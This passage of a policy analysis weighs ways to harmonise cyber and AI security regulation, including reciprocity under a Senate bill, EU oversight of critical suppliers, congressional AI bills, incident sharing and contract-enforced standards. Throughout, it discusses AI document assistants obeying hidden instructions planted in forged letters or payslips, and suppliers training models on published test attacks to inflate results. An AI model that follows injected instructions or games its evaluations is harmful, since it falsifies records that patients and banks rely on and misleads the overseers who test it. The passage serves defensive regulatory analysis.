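Reciprocity means one regulator accepts a test, finding or certificate made for another. It would save the document assistant's supplier the most money where customers use the product in the same way, as the two banks do.

Federal contractors and health companies might gain more than banks. Of the 117 federal cybersecurity rules that GAO counted, 25 require companies to report security reviews, audits or assessments to an agency. Eight of these are for health, but only two are for finance and two for defence. A company that sells IT services to several federal departments may have to send similar results to each.

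The Senate bill would introduce reciprocity in stages:

1. The National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, would chair a committee of the heads of regulatory agencies.
2. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the committee would develop a common baseline and a process for agencies to accept each other's findings.
3. Within 90 days of publication, three to five agencies would start a voluntary trial with three to six requirements. Companies that joined could get waivers from those requirements if they met the terms of the trial.
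4. Within a year of the end of the trial and a report to Congress, the White House budget office would tell all agencies how to make their requirements consistent with the baseline.

If every stage took the full time allowed and the trial lasted a year, the final guidance would arrive more than three years after the bill became law.

*Cyber Regulatory Harmonization*, by lawyers at the firm Wiley, calls reciprocity the bill's one "relatively simple and straightforward mechanism". Reciprocity is less simple for attacks on AI, because regulators have few tests to share. No rule explicitly requires any of the five users of the document assistant to test for hidden instructions, so reciprocity by itself would not change what any of them must do.

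Regulators can make reciprocity work when they agree on what to check. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a device maker's quality system serves regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. But the auditors examine the company's processes and don't test its products against attacks, and each country still decides which devices to allow on its market.

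Reciprocity can also spread a weak test. If one agency accepts a test with 40 old injections and all the others must accept its verdict, suppliers will take their products to that agency. The bill's definition of reciprocity covers accepting either an "assessment" or a "conclusion", but an agency that accepts only the test records can still apply its own pass mark and ask for more scenarios. The supplier would avoid paying to repeat the shared part of the test, and a lenient verdict in one sector would not bind another.

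The bill's prospects are poor. In December 2024, a committee approved an earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act* (2024), with an amendment, but it did not become law. The senators introduced the current version in May 2025, and PolicySoup's *S. 1875 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists it as still in committee. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

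Agencies could do much of this without the bill, but they have made little progress. GAO reported in July 2026 that a voluntary forum of cyber regulators had been inactive since late 2024, and that the White House had paused harmonisation work under a 2024 security memorandum while reviewing that memorandum. The administration promised to streamline regulation in its national cyber strategy of March 2026, but had not yet published plans for carrying out the strategy. The National Cyber Director's office did not answer GAO's questions.

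### Check the supplier once

A bank, a hospital and a contractor may all use the same model, so it seems wasteful for each to examine it separately. A single check could also provide evidence to small customers who lack the bargaining power to obtain it themselves.

#### The EU's critical suppliers

The European Union already has such a system for finance. Under DORA, the three European financial supervisory authorities use financial firms' registers of their technology contracts to identify suppliers that are critical to the sector. One authority then leads the oversight of each supplier and can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses information or an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

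The recommendations are not binding. A supplier may refuse to follow one if it explains why, though the overseer can publicise an inadequate explanation. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

The first list, published in November 2025, contained 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which also host AI models, but no company that mainly develops them. An overseer could ask a cloud company how it tests its models against hidden instructions, and a hospital might benefit from any improvement. But the overseer works for the financial sector and has no duty to send its findings to the hospital.

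#### The US banking agencies' proposal

In September 2026, the three US bank agencies and the credit union regulator proposed new guidance on managing suppliers to replace their 2023 guidance. Comments are due by 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would remain responsible for what their suppliers do, and the new guidance, like the old, would not be binding.

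The banking agencies' proposed guidance on third-party risk could make joint testing easier. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) points out that banks could manage supplier risk through a consortium or a standard-setting organisation, or use the results of outside auditors. For example, twenty small banks could split the cost of a $40,000 attack test and pay $2,000 each.

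Industry groups have also proposed joint arrangements. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) contains recommendations on supplier oversight from the association, the Independent Community Bankers of America and two fintech groups. The law firm Clark Hill describes BISDO, a proposed scheme to certify suppliers. All banks could use its certificates, but small banks would gain the most because they have the fewest staff to investigate suppliers. The scheme could also help regulators see more of the companies that banks depend on.

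In other respects, the proposal could weaken scrutiny of the payslip assistant. Banks would concentrate on "higher-risk" relationships, in which a disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or material harm to the bank's finances. An assistant that follows a hidden instruction is still running, so a bank might not consider it disrupted, and one false income figure would not materially harm a bank with $200 billion in assets. A bank could also decide that other factors make up for a supplier's refusal to share information. The agencies reasonably want to reduce box-ticking and give new suppliers a fairer chance, but a bank can't judge resistance to attack from a supplier's general reputation.

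#### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI models, and none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

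| Proposal | What sets it apart | What it could do for the five users |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluations might produce evidence, but no required level of resistance |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | A check before any of them could use the model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | A financial reason for the supplier to reduce successful injections |

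The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act could matter most for hidden instructions. If an assistant obeyed a forged letter and harmed a patient, the developer might have to pay, even if no regulator had tested for that attack. Courts would have to decide how much to blame a hospital that let the assistant edit records without review. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

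All three proposals target advanced models that could do large-scale harm. Evaluators might spend their time on weapons and cyberattacks and never try a doctored payslip, as with the EU AI Act's tests for systemic risk. There is some pressure for a law closer to the banks' problem. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the federal banking agencies, which left agentic AI out of their guidance, with attorneys general who want Congress to cover it.

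#### Why a tested model can still be unsafe

A deployer can invalidate a supplier's test without changing the model. A bank might let an assistant write to its loan system when the supplier tested it only on answering questions, and a hospital might feed it scanned letters when the supplier tested only typed text. Each customer also adds its own instructions, filters and data connections. Anthropic's uneven results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much the setup around a model matters.

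The risk also grows with the number of documents. If hidden instructions succeed 1% of the time in the supplier's single-document tests, a forger who plants one in each of the 12 documents in a loan file would succeed with about 11% of files, assuming the attempts are independent.

A supplier's certificate should therefore replace only the part of the test that concerns the model. Suppose a test costs $40,000, of which $30,000 covers the model and $10,000 covers the customer's permissions, filters and documents. If five customers share the model test and run the rest separately, they spend $80,000 instead of $200,000. The shared part would have to be repeated when the supplier changes the model, and each customer would have to repeat its own part when it gives the assistant new powers.

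### Shared incident reports and a shared vocabulary

Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among ten AI security priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Common terms would make incident reports easier to compare.

The US Department of Homeland Security worked out much of this for ordinary cyber incidents in 2023. Its report made eight recommendations and proposed three changes to the law, as GAO told the Senate in June 2024. The recommendations included model definitions of a reportable incident and of reporting deadlines and triggers. According to GAO, the department had reported no progress in carrying them out by May 2026.

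A shared report of an attack on an AI system could be short. It might give the type of attack in NIST's terms, how the attacker's input reached the model, the model and version, what the assistant had permission to do, and what it did. From these facts, an analyst could notice that the same prompt injection had hit a clinic, a bank and a shipyard within a week.

To get the missing reports, lawmakers would also have to extend the reporting requirement to cases where an attacker falsifies a record without stealing one. Shared terms alone would give the hospital no more reason than it has now to tell the federal government about a false allergy note.

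Companies worry that another form would add to their burden. One participant in GAO's panel already had to report incidents to a regulator within one hour and expected CIRCIA to require another report within 72 hours. *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) describes similar complaints from three critical infrastructure sectors about conflicting and redundant rules. Agencies could avoid most of the added burden by putting a few questions about AI on the forms they already use. CISA has said it will explore letting financial firms satisfy two agencies with one report.

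Fear of the consequences is a harder problem. Clinton argues that existing legal protections for sharing threat information date from before prompt manipulation and model poisoning were recognised categories of threat, and that organisations won't share information without legal protection. Participants in the GAO panel also wanted confidentiality for shared information, according to HSToday's *GAO*. US hospitals have had similar protection since 2005. They can send confidential reports of errors to patient safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those reports for a lawsuit. But this confidentiality may mean that the patient never learns that an attacker caused the error. A law could keep the shared report confidential while preserving the hospital's separate duty to tell the patient.

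### Incentives in place of mandates

The Internet Security Alliance would rather have government reward good security than require it. The reward could be a grant, a tax credit, an advantage in bidding for government contracts or protection from some lawsuits.

US health law already has a modest incentive for good security. Since January 2021, the US health department has had to consider, when deciding on HIPAA penalties, whether a hospital had followed recognised security practices for the previous 12 months. The practices are voluntary, but hospitals that follow them may pay less after a breach. The department could add tests for hidden instructions to the practices it recognises.

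Funding would work best where a small organisation's weakness endangers others. In the earlier example of three organisations with shared records, a yearly grant of a little over $21,000 would make the $50,000 improvement worthwhile for the clinic. A mandate would reduce risk by the same amount, but the clinic would have to pay for the improvement itself.

Clinton warns that requirements designed for large companies can push small but essential providers out of a market. The Pentagon suspended the second phase of its contractor certification scheme partly because of this risk, so the argument has some merit even if companies also use it to avoid regulation.

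But incentives, like voluntary standards, may not attract the suppliers whose customers most need protection. They also require a good test, because without one government couldn't verify the security it was paying for. Clinton concedes that nearly all incentives rely on independent assessment, and that there aren't enough competent assessors.

A sensible compromise is to require testing where a failure could kill someone or spread to other organisations, and to help small users pay for it. This is compatible with the alliance's own preference for requirements that vary with risk.

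### An industry standard enforced by contract

PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry body for testing and auditing AI, though AI developers disagree about who should evaluate models and how often. It suggests payment standards as a model because they turn broad questions of trust into testable technical requirements.

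The payment card industry has had a common security standard, PCI DSS, since 2004. Visa, Mastercard and the other main card networks contractually require the banks that process card payments to make merchants comply, and the banks include that requirement in their own contracts with merchants. A merchant that breaks the rules can be fined or lose the right to accept cards. The largest merchants have a formal assessment every year, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire.

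An AI model supplier could require every customer to test its own installation before letting the assistant change records, and customers could require the supplier to show them its own test results. These terms would apply equally to the bank, the hospital and the contractor, whatever their regulators demanded, and could apply across borders. Of the six proposals, only this one could cover the hospital's note-taking tool everywhere without government action.

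This proposal depends on someone having both the power and the motive to enforce the terms. Card networks can cut off a shop, and they and their member banks have a lot to lose from fraud. An AI supplier can cut off a hospital too, but it would lose a customer, and it suffers little if a false allergy note harms a patient. Suppliers would also be writing the standard for their own products. Large buyers could push them to comply. If several big banks refused to buy any assistant without a report in the shared format, the supplier would have to produce one, and it could give the same report to a clinic at little extra cost.

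### Did breaches fall when earlier security rules came into line?

The record of the card standard is mixed. The payment processor Heartland had passed its assessment before thieves stole data on about 130 million cards, in a breach that became public in January 2009. The retailer Target said it was certified as compliant in September 2013, about two months before attackers began stealing the details of 40 million cards. Visa maintained after the Heartland breach that no breached company had yet been found fully compliant at the time of its breach. If that is true, a certificate was poor evidence of how well a company would be protected a few months later.

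Many companies also fail to stay compliant. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that 27.9% of organisations maintained full compliance in 2019, down from 55.4% in 2016. None of this shows how many breaches the standard prevented, because all the card networks adopted it, so there is no comparable group without it.

Moving the cost of fraud had a clearer effect. In October 2015, the US card networks made shops without chip readers pay for most counterfeit fraud that a chip would have stopped. The Federal Reserve's payments study estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud in remote payments, such as online purchases, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, but some thieves probably switched to remote payments because chips didn't protect them. A rule that covers only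 hidden text in documents could likewise lead attackers to use images or voice messages.

Laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches offer another comparison, because US states adopted broadly similar ones at different times. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found in 2011 that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. This is evidence that extending a duty to places without one can reduce harm, but it is little evidence of what merging existing duties would do.

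Most of the evidence on merged duties concerns process. After GAO found that federal agencies were imposing conflicting security requirements on state governments, it made 12 recommendations for better coordination. GAO reports that the agencies had carried out 11 of them by March 2026. Those changes should have saved some state employees from duplicate assessments, but the number of recommendations carried out doesn't show whether breaches fell. HSToday reports that participants in GAO's panel asked for metrics of how well regulation works. Agencies that align their AI rules could collect such data by recording attack success rates before and after the change.

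### The case against uniform rules

#### Stakes and attackers differ

An army faces enemies who will spend years learning to fool one drone, while most payslip forgers will give up and try another bank. The same pass mark would be too low for the drone or needlessly expensive for the bank. This is a strong argument against a single pass mark and against making one regulator accept another's decision. It isn't an argument against a common baseline that lets each sector set its own pass marks, or against sharing test records. Nor is it an argument against sharing incident reports, since users with very different stakes can still benefit from learning about the same attack.

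#### Companies train for the test

When passing one test lets a supplier sell in several markets, the supplier has more reason to prepare for that test specifically. Suppose attacks that use hidden instructions succeed 20% of the time, and the supplier trains its model on the 500 attacks in a published test. Those attacks then succeed only 1% of the time, but new ones still succeed 15% of the time. The test report would show a 95% reduction in successful attacks, although the reduction for new attacks, which customers will also face, is only 25%.

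Reciprocity, supplier certificates, incentives and the contract standard all make this problem worse, because they make a good result worth more money. They are workable only if the shared part is a procedure and testers write new attacks each time. A testing body could also keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly. This would make results from different years harder to compare, but that drawback is worth accepting to get meaningful results.

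#### One set of defences can fail everywhere

If a rule told all users to install the same filter, an attacker who found a way past it could use that method against all of them. Common rules could also favour the few suppliers who can afford to comply, leaving more users with the same model. These risks are a strong argument against mandating particular defences and a weaker one against supplier certificates, since many customers may choose whichever model was certified first.

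A common test has less of this effect, because two suppliers can pass it with different models and safeguards. Supplier oversight may even help, because somebody has to find out how many users depend on the same model. Clinton complains that there is no way to observe this across sectors. The EU's registers of technology contracts provide some of this information for finance, and hospitals and defence contractors could keep similar ones.

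#### A compromise may lower the strictest level

Regulators who negotiate a common rule may compromise between strict and lenient requirements. If the FDA had to accept a test designed for small banks, patients could lose protection they have now. The Senate bill carries some of this risk. Its definition of harmonisation allows sectors to go beyond the minimum, but its committee would look for requirements that are "overly burdensome", and companies in the trial could get waivers lasting up to seven years.

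A baseline avoids the problem if it sets only a minimum. Reciprocity can avoid it by working in one direction, so that a bank examiner may accept a test that satisfied the FDA, but the FDA may still ask for more than a bank's test contains. The three AI proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. The contract standard is the most vulnerable to the problem, because the companies that must meet it would have to agree on it, and any large supplier could threaten to leave if the others set the requirements too high.
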